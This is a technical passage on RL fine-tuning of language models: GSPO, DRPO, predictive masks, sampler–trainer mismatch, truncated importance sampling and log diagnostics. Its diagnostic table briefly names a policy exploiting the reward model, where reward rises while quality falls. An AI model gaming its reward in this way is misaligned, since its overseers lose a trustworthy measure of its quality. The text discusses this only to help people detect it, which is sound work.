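Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025, also keeps or drops whole responses, but it uses a ratio instead of a divergence. The sequence ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

sequence ratio = (product of the token ratios)^(1/length)

GSPO applies PPO's clipped objective to this number, with an interval of only about 0.9997 to 1.0004. Even so, a 1,000-token response can become 49% more likely as a whole before it reaches the upper limit. A single token with a ratio of 1.5 is enough to push such a response over that limit if the other tokens' probabilities haven't changed.

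The geometric mean lets increases and decreases in token probability cancel. If half the tokens in a response have a ratio of 2 and the other half 0.5, the sequence ratio is 1 and GSPO keeps the response. (The negative logarithm of the sequence ratio is the mean of k1 over the response.) GSPO therefore limits how much the sampled response's probability has changed, but not how far the policies' next-token distributions diverge along the response.

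Averaging makes the sequence ratio far less noisy than the full product but weakens the correction for later tokens. In the caveat example, the gradient for the first sentence still has the wrong sign before clipping. GSPO nevertheless trained more stably than GRPO in the Qwen team's experiments on math and programming with a mixture-of-experts model, even though it clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens.

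### Pulling tokens back instead of dropping them

A hard mask switches a token's gradient off abruptly, and does nothing to bring the token back once it is outside the limit. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace DPPO's mask with a smooth penalty. Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), maximises the average over sampled tokens of

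ratio · advantage − |advantage|/(2δ) · old(a) · (ratio − 1)²

This multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by a weight:

weight = 1 − s · |new(a) − old(a)|/δ

where s is 1 if the gradient would move the token further from its old probability and −1 if it would move it back.

Suppose a token has an old probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, and δ is 0.2. Its weight is 1 at the start, 0.5 when its probability reaches 0.6, and zero at 0.7, where DPPO's binary TV mask would take effect. At 0.8 the weight is −0.5, so the gradient reverses and lowers the probability. If the advantage were negative, the weight at 0.6 would be 1.5, which would speed up the probability's return to 0.5.

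DRPO's penalty has the same quadratic form as the one in *Simple Policy Optimization*, but is multiplied by old(a). If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its ratio is 10. With a positive advantage and a limit of 0.2 in both methods, *Simple Policy Optimization* gives the token a weight of −44, while DRPO gives it 0.955. Low-probability tokens are common enough for this difference to matter. Tokens with an old probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of the samples from a 30-billion-parameter model.

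Yao and colleagues tested DRPO on mathematics problems in six combinations of model and numerical precision, and it matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in each. Training without a trust region sometimes worked well, but accuracy dropped during the run in three of the six settings, once from 0.25 to 0.17. Removing the factor |advantage| from the penalty made training unstable, because the point where the weight reaches zero then depends on the size of the advantage.

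In a further test, applying the penalty only to tokens outside DPPO's limit worked about as well as applying it to all tokens. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from pulling back tokens that have already moved too far.

The experiments used a "regularization threshold" of 12.5, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If that number is δ in the formula, then because a probability can't change by more than 1, the weight always stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient never reverses. If 12.5 is instead the multiplier 1/(2δ), then δ is 0.04 and the method works as described. Anyone reusing the setting should check how the code applies it.

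### Predicting whether a step will raise the divergence

DPPO measures divergence over many tokens but still uses the sampled token's ratio to determine whether a gradient points outwards. The two can disagree, because raising one token's probability lowers those of all the others. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, therefore calculate how a small step on the sampled token k would change the KL from old to new:

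change = (new(k) − old(k)) + Σ new(i) · (old(i) − new(i)), summed over all tokens i

This is the rate of change when the advantage is positive, and a negative advantage reverses its sign. The mask drops a token only if its KL already exceeds the threshold and the step would raise that KL further. DPPO's ratio test corresponds to using only the first bracket.

Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, and the new policy gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The second token is sampled and has a positive advantage. Its ratio is 1.25, so DPPO would treat the gradient as pointing outwards and drop it. But the formula gives 0.05 − 0.205, or about −0.16. Raising the second token's probability takes probability mainly from the first token, which has grown far too much, so the step reduces the KL and the predictive mask keeps the gradient.

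In practice, the program estimates the sum from the top 20 tokens. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of handling the remaining tokens and found almost no difference in performance. With the binary KL, the prediction always agrees with the ratio test, so the new mask makes a difference only with top-K estimates.

The direct evidence for better predictions is modest. Zhou and colleagues applied both masks to 61 batches of 1,024 responses and measured the KL again after a real update. On average, 1,435 tokens per batch were outside the limit, and the masks disagreed on about 82 of them. The KL rose for 34.2% of the disputed tokens that the predictive mask kept and 36.9% of those that the ratio test kept. The predictive mask did better in 38 of the 61 batches, which could happen by chance. It makes errors partly because its formula treats each token separately, while a real update combines gradients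 from all tokens.

The training results were more favourable. Predictive masks gave higher accuracy on competition mathematics than DPPO's top-K KL mask in models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.05 hurt every method, so the threshold seems to matter more here than Qi and colleagues found with the binary KL. The masks differ on so few tokens that repeated training runs would be needed to be confident that better predictions caused the gain. Qi and Zhou co-wrote the papers on DPPO, DRPO and predictive masks, so the three papers do not independently confirm one another's results.

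### Comparing the methods

The quantities in the table determine which gradients a method keeps or how it weights them, but none of the methods limits the size of the next step. Of the newer masks here, only DPPO with binary TV has results from a learned reward model.

| Method | Quantity it tests | Data it drops | Extra cost | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch skipping | Mean ratio, upper limit only | Whole minibatches | None | Included in an RLHF library |
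| Dual clipping | Ratio when the advantage is negative | Single tokens | None | A video game |
| Clip-Higher | Sampled token's ratio | Single tokens | None | Mathematics |
| DPPO, binary | Sampled token's change in probability | Single tokens | Negligible | Mathematics and other reasoning tasks, RLHF |
| DPPO, top-K | Divergence over the likeliest tokens | Single tokens | 20 stored probabilities per position | Mathematics |
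| TRM | Largest or average KL in a response | Whole responses | Full old distributions | Mathematics |
| GSPO | Mean log-ratio of a response | Whole responses | Negligible | Mathematics and programming |
| DRPO | Sampled token's change in probability | None | Negligible | Mathematics |
| Predictive mask | Top-K KL and its predicted change | Single tokens | Same as DPPO, top-K | Mathematics |

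## Choosing which policy to measure from when sampler and trainer differ

Every clip, mask or penalty on the distance from the old policy needs the old policy's probabilities. Current systems have two sets of these, one from the sampler and one from the trainer, which often differ. The ratio of new to old probability can then differ from 1 before the first gradient step, and developers have to choose which set to use for the old policy.

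### Where the gap comes from

The sampler and trainer load the same weights, but the sampler's code is tuned for fast generation and the trainer's for computing gradients. They may round to different precisions and add numbers in different orders, and the order affects the result because precision is finite. The number of responses a program processes at once can also change the order of addition.

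The effect is tiny for most tokens but large for a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model in which the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break. In a training run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1 nat, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.7 or 0.37, far outside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2.

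Mixture-of-experts models have larger gaps, because a rounding difference can send a token through different sub-networks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting ratio as

trainer/sampler = p + (1 − p) · exp(gap)

where p is the trainer's probability of the token and the gap is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A gap of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.58 when p is 0.1 but only 1.006 when p is 0.99. In their measurements, the typical size of the gap hardly depended on p, so the ratio is most volatile for unlikely tokens.

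Stale weights are another source of mismatch. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates, so a response may come from weights that are several updates old. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources exactly:

log(new/sampler) = log(new/recomputed) + log(recomputed/sampler)

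Here "recomputed" is the trainer's probability at the sampler's weights. The first part, the policy lag, comes from training, and the second from numerical differences. With a sampler using 8-bit numbers, the numerical part stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training. With 16-bit numbers it was below 0.001, but when the sampler kept its original weights, the policy lag grew about a hundredfold.

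### Two anchors and the decoupled objective

The choice of old policy can reverse what clipping does. In this example, both tokens have a positive advantage and the clip range is 0.2.

| | Sampler's recorded probability | Trainer's recomputed probability | New probability | Ratio to recorded | Ratio to recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Token B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

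Training has not yet changed token A's probability, but clipping on the recorded ratio removes its gradient. Clipping on the recomputed ratio instead removes the gradient of token B, whose probability under the new policy is exactly what it was when the sampler chose it.

Using recorded probabilities avoids an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate saves about 25% of training compute. But the sampler must return probabilities from the distribution it drew from, after any temperature scaling or removal of unlikely tokens. It should also return token IDs, because retokenizing the decoded text can produce a different sequence.

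The decoupled objective, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman introduced in 2022, uses both sets of probabilities. In the form that Yu and colleagues give for language models, each token contributes

mismatch · min(ratio · advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

with mismatch = recomputed/sampler and ratio = new/recomputed. The program treats the mismatch as a constant. It corrects for the sampler's having chosen the token with a different probability, while the clip limits movement from the recomputed policy.

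For an unclipped token, the two factors multiply to new/sampler, the same weight that the recorded probabilities would give, so decoupling changes only which tokens are clipped. Decoupling also lets an asynchronous program use a newer anchor. The program can limit movement from the trainer's policy just before the current batch while still correcting for a sampler that used older weights. The correction accounts for the probability of each token given its context, but not for the different contexts that the trainer's policy would have produced.

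### Qi and colleagues' stability test

Qi and colleagues compared the anchors on 1,460 mathematics problems. The starting model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, could already solve these problems some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. The maximum context was 8,000 tokens.

All the methods used the same form of gradient:

mask · min(new/sampler, C) · advantage · ∇log new(token)

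They differed in the mask, in the policy from which it measured distance, and in the cap C on the weight.

| Method | Mask | Measured from | Cap C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | – | None | Collapse |
| Policy gradient, truncated (CISPO) | None | – | 3 | Earlier collapse |
| MiniRL | Ratio outside 0.8 to 1.28 | Recomputed | None | Collapse |
| MiniRL, truncated | Ratio outside 0.8 to 1.28 | Recomputed | 3 | Earlier collapse |
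| GRPO with Clip-Higher | Ratio outside 0.8 to 1.28 | Recorded | None | Not among the reported collapses |
| Divergence PPO | TV above 0.15 or KL above 0.05 | Recorded | None | Stable, nearly perfect reward |

MiniRL is a decoupled method because it weights tokens by the sampler's probabilities but clips around the recomputed ones. The clearest evidence on the anchor comes from a further run of the stable KL version of Divergence PPO, in which the team changed only the mask's anchor, to the recomputed probabilities. The gap between sampler and trainer then grew, and performance collapsed.

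The team then looked for the smallest mask that would stabilise the plain policy gradient. Dropping only tokens with a negative advantage whose new probability was at least 0.5 below the sampler's, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.40, was enough. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 didn't prevent collapse, and neither did a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed probability.

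The failure of the recomputed version suggests that the harmful tokens include many on which the sampler and trainer already disagreed. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.95 and the trainer gives it 0.60 at the same weights. If the trainer's probability then falls to 0.40, the recomputed version measures a drop of 0.20 instead of 0.55, and the mask does not exclude the token. Qi and colleagues suspect that strongly penalising high-probability tokens damages what the model has learned.

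Ordinary PPO clipping would also block all of these updates if it used recorded probabilities, because a drop of 0.5 in probability always brings the ratio to 0.5 or lower. The experiment therefore supports measuring from recorded probabilities more strongly than it supports any particular mask. However, it used only one small model in low-precision arithmetic, and the team's larger runs used recorded probabilities for every method, so they don't test that choice again.

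### Recorded probabilities are not a complete cure

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports a later experiment on the same problems, with a control that Qi and colleagues lacked: a sampler called VeXact that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The experiment used VeXact to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and compared VeXact with an ordinary sampler under both anchors.

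| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| No mismatch | Stays around 0.93 |
| Ordinary sampler, recorded probabilities | Falls to about 0.4 |
| Ordinary sampler, recomputed probabilities | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, then falls to nearly zero after about 1,665 |

Training with the recorded probabilities avoided complete collapse but still lost more than half of the reward. The paper's explanation is that the gradient passes through the trainer's arithmetic, so an update can improve the trainer's probabilities without improving what the sampler writes. In a check on the first ten steps of another run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. It is surprising that VeXact had none, because tokens share weights, so updates for some tokens can push the probabilities of others the wrong way even without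 a mismatch.

Mismatch can also ruin a run that takes one gradient step per batch and uses no clipping. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training reward under the ordinary sampler fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the run without mismatch reached 0.753.

Using recomputed probabilities as the anchor also made the problem hard to see in the KL measurements. During the first 700 steps, KL between the new policy and the recomputed old policy stayed almost flat, although the reward was already falling. In the run that used the recorded probabilities, KL measured from them rose visibly. A program that clips around recomputed probabilities should therefore also log the new policy's distance from the sampler.

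Plain recomputation, without the decoupled objective's mismatch weight, can also produce log-probability gradients that don't average to zero over the sampled tokens, as they should. Suppose the sampler assigns each of two tokens probability 0.5, and the trainer assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the first token's logit is 0.4 if the sampler drew the first token and −0.6 if it drew the second, so the average over the sampler's draws is −0.1.

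If both tokens have an advantage of −1, the update therefore raises the first token's probability and moves the trainer further from the sampler. If both have an advantage of +1, the update moves the trainer closer. Li, Zhou and Lan, following 2026 work by Marek and Ryabinin, call this term the drift. Weighting the tokens by their trainer/sampler probability ratios, here 1.2 and 0.8, makes the average exactly zero.

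### The dispute over truncated importance sampling

These weights can become very large when the two programs assign very different probabilities to the same token. In 2025, Feng Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which replaces the mismatch weight with min(trainer/sampler, C). The cap limits the noise from extreme tokens but brings back part of the drift. In the two-token example, a cap of 1.1 leaves an average of −0.02.

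In a test by Qi and colleagues, both truncated methods collapsed sooner than the untruncated ones. They suspect that truncation mostly reduces the gradients of unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most. Their cap applied to the new/sampler ratio, which includes the policy's own movement as well as the numerical mismatch. They also used a cap of 5 in their larger runs, so their results don't rule out every cap.

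Yu and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems, three times per method, and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The first row lists the model families.

| Correction | Qwen1.5 | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
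| Drop tokens with extreme ratios (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap that depends on probability | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

TIS scored 0.2 to 0.9 points higher than no correction, but only the gain on Qwen3-30B was clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the Qwen1.5 model, a tighter cap of 1.13 reduced accuracy to 8.9%, compared with 28.9% before training. Capping large weights while also raising unusually small ones was just as harmful.

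The best method in the table is Yu and colleagues' own, which caps the weight at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The cap is about 3.1 when p is 0.1 and 1.23 when p is 0.9. The cap follows from their formula for the ratio, because a fixed limit on the gap in log-odds allows larger ratios for unlikely tokens. They also found that TIS's error is concentrated on unlikely tokens, which supports Qi and colleagues' explanation.

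Li, Zhou and Lan tested whether the source of the mismatch matters. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. One sampler used 8-bit arithmetic, and another kept its original weights for the whole run. The table gives test accuracy and the KL from models trained without mismatch, scaled so that 1 is the typical KL between two such models.

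| Correction | 8-bit sampler: KL | 8-bit sampler: accuracy | Stale sampler: KL | Stale sampler: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO clip around the trainer before each batch | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| TIS and score centring | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Score centring removes the drift by subtracting the sampler's average of ∇log new at each position. Training without mismatch reached 46.5%. TIS therefore worked well for the 8-bit sampler but only partly for the stale sampler, at least over 40 steps. The experiments support using a loose cap rather than a tight one, but they don't show that any fixed cap can keep a long run stable.

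### Reducing the mismatch at its source

Higher precision is the simplest way to shrink the numerical gap. FP16 uses the same memory as the common BF16 format but keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of 8, with a narrower range. Qi and co-workers proposed using FP16 in both programs. Yu and colleagues later found that this raised average accuracy by less than 0.3 points on each of their three models, probably because higher precision does not ensure that both programs choose the same experts.

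Router replay addresses that problem, but the sampler has to record its choices of experts and send them to the trainer. Qi and colleagues found that router replay further improved Divergence PPO.

A more thorough solution is to use the same code in both the sampler and the trainer, and to fix the order of every addition, as VeXact does. Fixing the order slows generation, so this solution may be more useful for diagnosis than for every training run. If a run becomes stable with the exact sampler and nothing else has changed, the mismatch caused the instability.

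### How stale the data may be

More accurate arithmetic does not help when the sampler uses old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan argue that this lag is more dangerous than a numerical gap because its effect can grow. The lag biases the update, which moves the trainer further from the sampler and increases the next bias. An 8-bit sampler's error, by contrast, stayed roughly constant.

The choice of anchor also affected the stale runs. PPO clipping around the trainer's policy just before each batch did no better than the same four updates without clipping, because the clip did not account for any earlier movement. A combined method that clips around the trainer's probabilities at the sampler's old weights kept the KL at 1.9 on the same scale. This method uses centring to remove the numerical drift, so its success is consistent with the failure of recomputed anchors in Qi and colleagues' test.

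Accuracy in the stale runs reached only about 32% even with the best corrections, compared with 46.5% without mismatch. Reweighting can keep a run from collapsing and still leave old data less useful than new data.

There is no universal limit on the number of steps. According to Li, Zhou and Lan, Song and colleagues found in 2026 that asynchronous GRPO becomes unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps between synchronisations reaches a constant value. A run that tolerates 8 steps should therefore tolerate about 16 at half the learning rate. Li, Zhou and Lan's own runs fit this rule, since updates at two learning rates followed the same curve when plotted against that product. However, those runs used plain gradient descent, while most language-model runs use Adam.

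They propose the effective sample size as a more direct limit:

effective share of the batch = 1 / average of ratio²

The ratio is a token's new probability divided by its probability recomputed at the sampler's weights. If 1% of tokens have a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 0.91, the weighted batch carries about as much information as 55% of its tokens, so the share is 0.55. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share fell below one half at step 11. TIS began to deviate from normal training at that step, and by step 30 its KL was 152 times the usual difference between runs. Copying the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the share fell below one half prevented this deviation.

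Other recent methods act on similar signals. According to Li, Zhou and Lan, Huang and colleagues' 2026 method lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, and Guan and colleagues' method resets the anchor when masks leave fewer than 90% of tokens. The threshold of one half comes from very small models on a single puzzle, so larger runs may need a different value.

### What carries over to learned rewards

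All these comparisons of anchors, truncation and staleness used rewards that a program can check. The RLHF runs by Qi and colleagues compared only GRPO with Divergence PPO. The mismatch does not depend on the reward, so an RLHF run with a separate sampler faces the same choice of anchor. Measuring from recorded probabilities is the better-supported default if the sampler reports them correctly.

The thresholds and the speed of collapse may not carry over to RLHF. RLHF responses are often shorter than reasoning traces, so differences between the sampler and trainer have fewer tokens over which to accumulate. Failure is also harder to recognise. A run on solvable mathematics problems should approach a perfect score, but a learned reward has no such known endpoint and can keep rising as quality falls.

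In RLHF, the mismatch between sampler and trainer can also affect the penalty on distance from the reference model. If the sampler computes the policy's log-probabilities and the trainer computes the reference model's, the penalty includes the numerical gap between the two programs. With the 8-bit sampler's gap of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response could appear to have drifted by 10 nats before any training, more than the 6 or 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used as targets. The trainer should therefore compute both sets of log-probabilities for the penalty, even when the clip uses the sampler's recorded probabilities.

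## Deciding how much control a run needs and reading its logs

Each control adds code and settings, and some runs may not need every control. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF needs much less than PPO provides. They reason that a pretrained and fine-tuned model already writes sensible text, so destructively large updates should be rare. In most positions, one of their models gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely token and more than 90% to the top 16.

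### The case against clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to hold helpful and harmless conversations. They trained Llama-7B on the conversations only. Every run used a learned reward model and a reference penalty, and took two gradient steps per batch. Clipping was active on less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. When they removed both policy and value-function clipping from PPO on Llama-7B, the training reward rose slightly.

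A low clip fraction is weaker evidence of small updates than it seems. If each batch of samples gets two gradient steps, clipping can act only on the second, because the policy hasn't changed before the first. An average just under 5% over both steps would therefore mean almost 10% on the second. The clip fraction also stays low when the policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens, because a token that was already very likely can't gain enough probability to reach the upper limit on the ratio.

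The team also compared PPO with a plain policy gradient, which has neither clipping nor a probability ratio. On Llama-7B, the plain method had a win rate of 52.3% and PPO had 32.0%, as judged by GPT-4. Clipping can't explain most of this gap, since removing it alone made little difference. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain method, so the PPO baseline may have been poor.

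All these runs kept the reference penalty, which the team calls crucial for coherent text, so the result is evidence against clipping but not against limiting drift.

### Settings of published runs

Ahmadian and colleagues also used unusually gentle settings. The table compares them with the settings of other runs, including those in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, and *EPIC* (2026), which compares clipping methods on problems with checkable answers. Learning rates are in millionths. The last column is the learning rate times the number of gradient steps per batch, a rough guide to how far Adam can move a weight in one iteration.

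| Run | Steps per batch | Clip range | β | Gradient cap | Learning rate | Steps × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 4 | Library default | Fixed or adaptive | Library default | 14.1 | 56 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | Not stated | 2.55 or 3.74 | 20 or 30 |
| *Llama 2* | 8 | 0.2 | 0.01 or 0.005 | 1.0 | 1 | 8 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | 2 | With and without clipping | 0.03 or 0.10 | Not stated | 1 | 2 |
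| Hugging Face, current TRL defaults | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 3 | 12 |
| *EPIC* | 8 | Varies by method | 0.001, in the loss | 1.0 | 1 | 8 |

The product is four times as large for *Llama 2* as for Ahmadian and colleagues. If all the steps on a batch went in the same direction, that would make the KL divergence from the old policy about 16 times as large. The comparison is rough because the models, batch sizes and optimiser settings also differ, but it suggests that clipping had less effect in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs than in most.

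Some RLHF runs reuse their batches much more. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) describes four epochs of 16 minibatches, or 64 steps per batch, with a clip range of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.000001. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing RLHF methods with simulated feedback, uses four steps per batch and a learning rate that starts at 0.00001 and falls to zero.

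The TRL defaults in the table can work well. Hugging Face used them to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A language-model judge preferred 64.7% of its summaries, compared with 33.0% before PPO.

### Why other runs collapsed

Qi and colleagues found that runs without a trust region collapsed, which seems to contradict the case against clipping. Their starting model was also well trained and could already solve some of the problems, so a strong starting model does not by itself remove the need for a trust region.

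Batch reuse may explain part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues took four steps per batch instead of two. If the steps all go in the same direction, the KL before the fourth step is nine times the KL before the second. However, collapse can happen without reuse, since the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model described in the previous section failed with only one step per batch.

Run length explains less. Ahmadian and colleagues trained their Pythia models for 393 or 600 steps, while the mixture-of-experts run began to fail after step 280. Papers count steps differently, but the Pythia runs were probably long enough for such an early failure to appear. Model type doesn't explain everything either, because smaller models without separate experts have also collapsed.

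The evidence is strongest for the mismatch between sampler and trainer, because replacing the ordinary sampler with an exact one prevented the collapse with one step per batch. Ahmadian and colleagues don't mention a separate sampler. Their models mostly wrote a few dozen tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues allowed a context of 8,000 tokens, so any mismatch in Ahmadian's runs had far less text over which to accumulate.

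The source of the reward affects whether anyone notices a failure. Ahmadian and colleagues reported win rates for the checkpoint with the highest test reward and did not study over-optimisation, so a later drop in quality would not appear in their results. Mismatch over long responses, made worse by batch reuse, most likely caused the collapses. None of these experiments varied the factors one at a time with a learned reward, so this explanation is uncertain for RLHF.

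### An order of decisions

It makes sense to begin with a simple run and add controls in response to failures:

1. Count the gradient steps per batch, which is the number of epochs times the number of minibatches. With a single step, Lambert points out, the program can leave out the clipping code altogether. This assumes that the sampler and trainer agree.
2. Set the learning rate. A rate of 0.000001 to 0.000003 is a cautious starting point, with a short warm-up.
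3. Log the KL from the old policy and the KL from the reference model. The first needs a reading before every gradient step and another after the last.
4. Choose the clip range. The usual 0.2 is a reasonable default, and if clipping acts on only 1% of tokens, a small change to the range will probably make little difference.
5. Add another control if the log shows a failure it can address. Early stopping suits a KL that grows too large over the steps on a batch, a mask suits a few extreme tokens, and a stronger penalty suits harmful drift from the reference model.

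Choosing the learning rate comes before choosing the clip range because clipping cannot stabilise training when the rate is much too high. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. Without pretraining text mixed into the updates, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) similarly attributes PPO's success partly to stabilising techniques other than clipping.

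OpenAI also tested minibatches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses with a batch of 512. A minibatch of 32, which gives 16 steps per batch, did slightly better than 64, which gives eight. Minibatches of 8 and 16 brought no further improvement. This is direct evidence that moderate reuse can help in RLHF, but smaller minibatches also make each gradient noisier, so the test does not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

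With a learned reward, a small reference penalty is worth having from the start, because InstructGPT did badly without one. If the sampler is a separate program, it should record its probabilities from the first batch, because a mismatch with the trainer's probabilities can take hundreds of steps to cause a visible problem.

### From a log pattern to a first remedy

Lambert considers a clip fraction of 5% to 30% healthy and treats 0% or more than 50% as a warning. He calls these ranges illustrative, and they fit poorly for runs with small policy updates, such as those by Ahmadian and colleagues. The clip fraction was also low in Hugging Face's optimiser comparison, at most 2%.

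Clip fraction is more informative alongside KL. With a clip range of 0.2, every clipped token has a k2 value of at least 0.0166 nats. The average k2 is therefore at least 0.0166 times the clip fraction, or about 0.005 nats when the clip fraction is 30%. If the logged average is lower, the program is probably averaging the two metrics over different tokens or including padding.

If every ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the average k2 cannot exceed 0.025 nats. If it is higher and almost no tokens are clipped, either a few tokens' probabilities have changed a lot, or tokens' probabilities have moved against their advantages, which the clip fraction does not count.

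| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the old policy is not zero before the first step | Sampler and trainer disagree, or the program changed the temperature, dropout or token mask | Recompute the old probabilities in the trainer and compare them token by token |
| KL from the old policy jumps while reference KL stays flat | Steps are too large and the policy swings back and forth | Lower the learning rate |
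| Reference KL climbs while each update is small | Small updates add up in one direction | Evaluate the responses, and raise β or end the run if quality is falling |
| Clip fraction is high and KL is low | Many tokens are just outside the interval, or the averages are wrong | Check the averages, then take fewer steps per batch |
| Clip fraction is low and KL is rising | A few ratios are extreme, or tokens are moving against their advantages | Log the extreme ratios and mask those tokens if necessary |
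| Clip fraction and KL stay at exactly zero over several steps | The program is reusing old log-probabilities as the new ones | Recompute the new log-probabilities before each step |
| Gradient norm spikes | An outlier batch, or a division by a tiny spread of rewards | Inspect the batch, then cap the norm at a few times its usual value |
| Entropy falls towards zero | The policy keeps giving the same few answers | Read samples, then lower the learning rate or raise β |
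| Reward rises while response quality falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Return to an earlier checkpoint |

Detecting the last pattern requires a measure of quality that training does not optimise. Meta's team scored the Llama 2 models with a second, more general reward model trained on open preference data. According to *Llama 2*, the two measures had not diverged, possibly because the team kept updating its main reward model. Each run lasted between 200 and 400 iterations, and the team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. It also helps to check response length, since a steady increase can mean that the reward model favours long answers.

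The code can have bugs even when the log looks normal. Lambert lists several that let training continue while the model learns the wrong thing. For example, the code may include prompt tokens in the loss, or assign the reward to the last padding position instead of the last generated token. Checking a few responses token by token before a long run can catch both.

### A constructed run

The six iterations below are made up, and the policy moves faster than it would in a healthy run. Each batch contains 512 responses of 100 tokens, split into eight minibatches for one epoch. The clip range is 0.2 and β is 0.02. Early stopping ends an iteration when the KL from the old policy exceeds 0.015 nats per token. Within each iteration, all the steps go in the same direction.

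The table gives learning rates in millionths and reference KL in nats per response. The last three columns describe the policy at the start of the iteration. The win rate comes from a judge that compares the policy's answers with the reference model's on 2,000 held-out prompts.

| Iteration | Learning rate | Steps taken | Mean logged KL | KL after last step | Clip fraction | Reference KL | Reward | Win rate |
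|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 of 8 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 6% | 0 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 of 8 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 6% | 1.6 | 0.12 | 52% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 of 8 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 6% | 1.6 | 0.09 | 51% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.0011 | 0.004 | 1% | 1.6 | 0.11 | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.0011 | 0.004 | 1% | 3.6 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 6 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.0011 | 0.004 | 1% | 6.4 | 0.45 | 53% |

Each of the first three iterations stops halfway, so half of the responses never contribute to a gradient, even though the mean KL looks harmless and the clip fraction is within Lambert's healthy range. Each update moves the policy about 1.6 nats per response (0.016 × 100), but the second and third updates take it no further from the reference model. The policy keeps changing direction, and the reward has stopped improving.

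The KL readings before each step are 0, 0.001, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.016, and the last one triggers the stop. Halving the learning rate would cut the KL after the first step to 0.00025. All eight steps would then run without triggering the stop, but the policy would still end up 0.016 nats from where it started. The developer therefore cuts the rate to a quarter of its original value, which reduces the KL after eight steps to 0.004.

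From the fourth iteration, the program uses every response and the updates accumulate. The clip fraction drops to 1%, below Lambert's range, even though training is going better. The win rate reaches 59% at the start of the fifth iteration.

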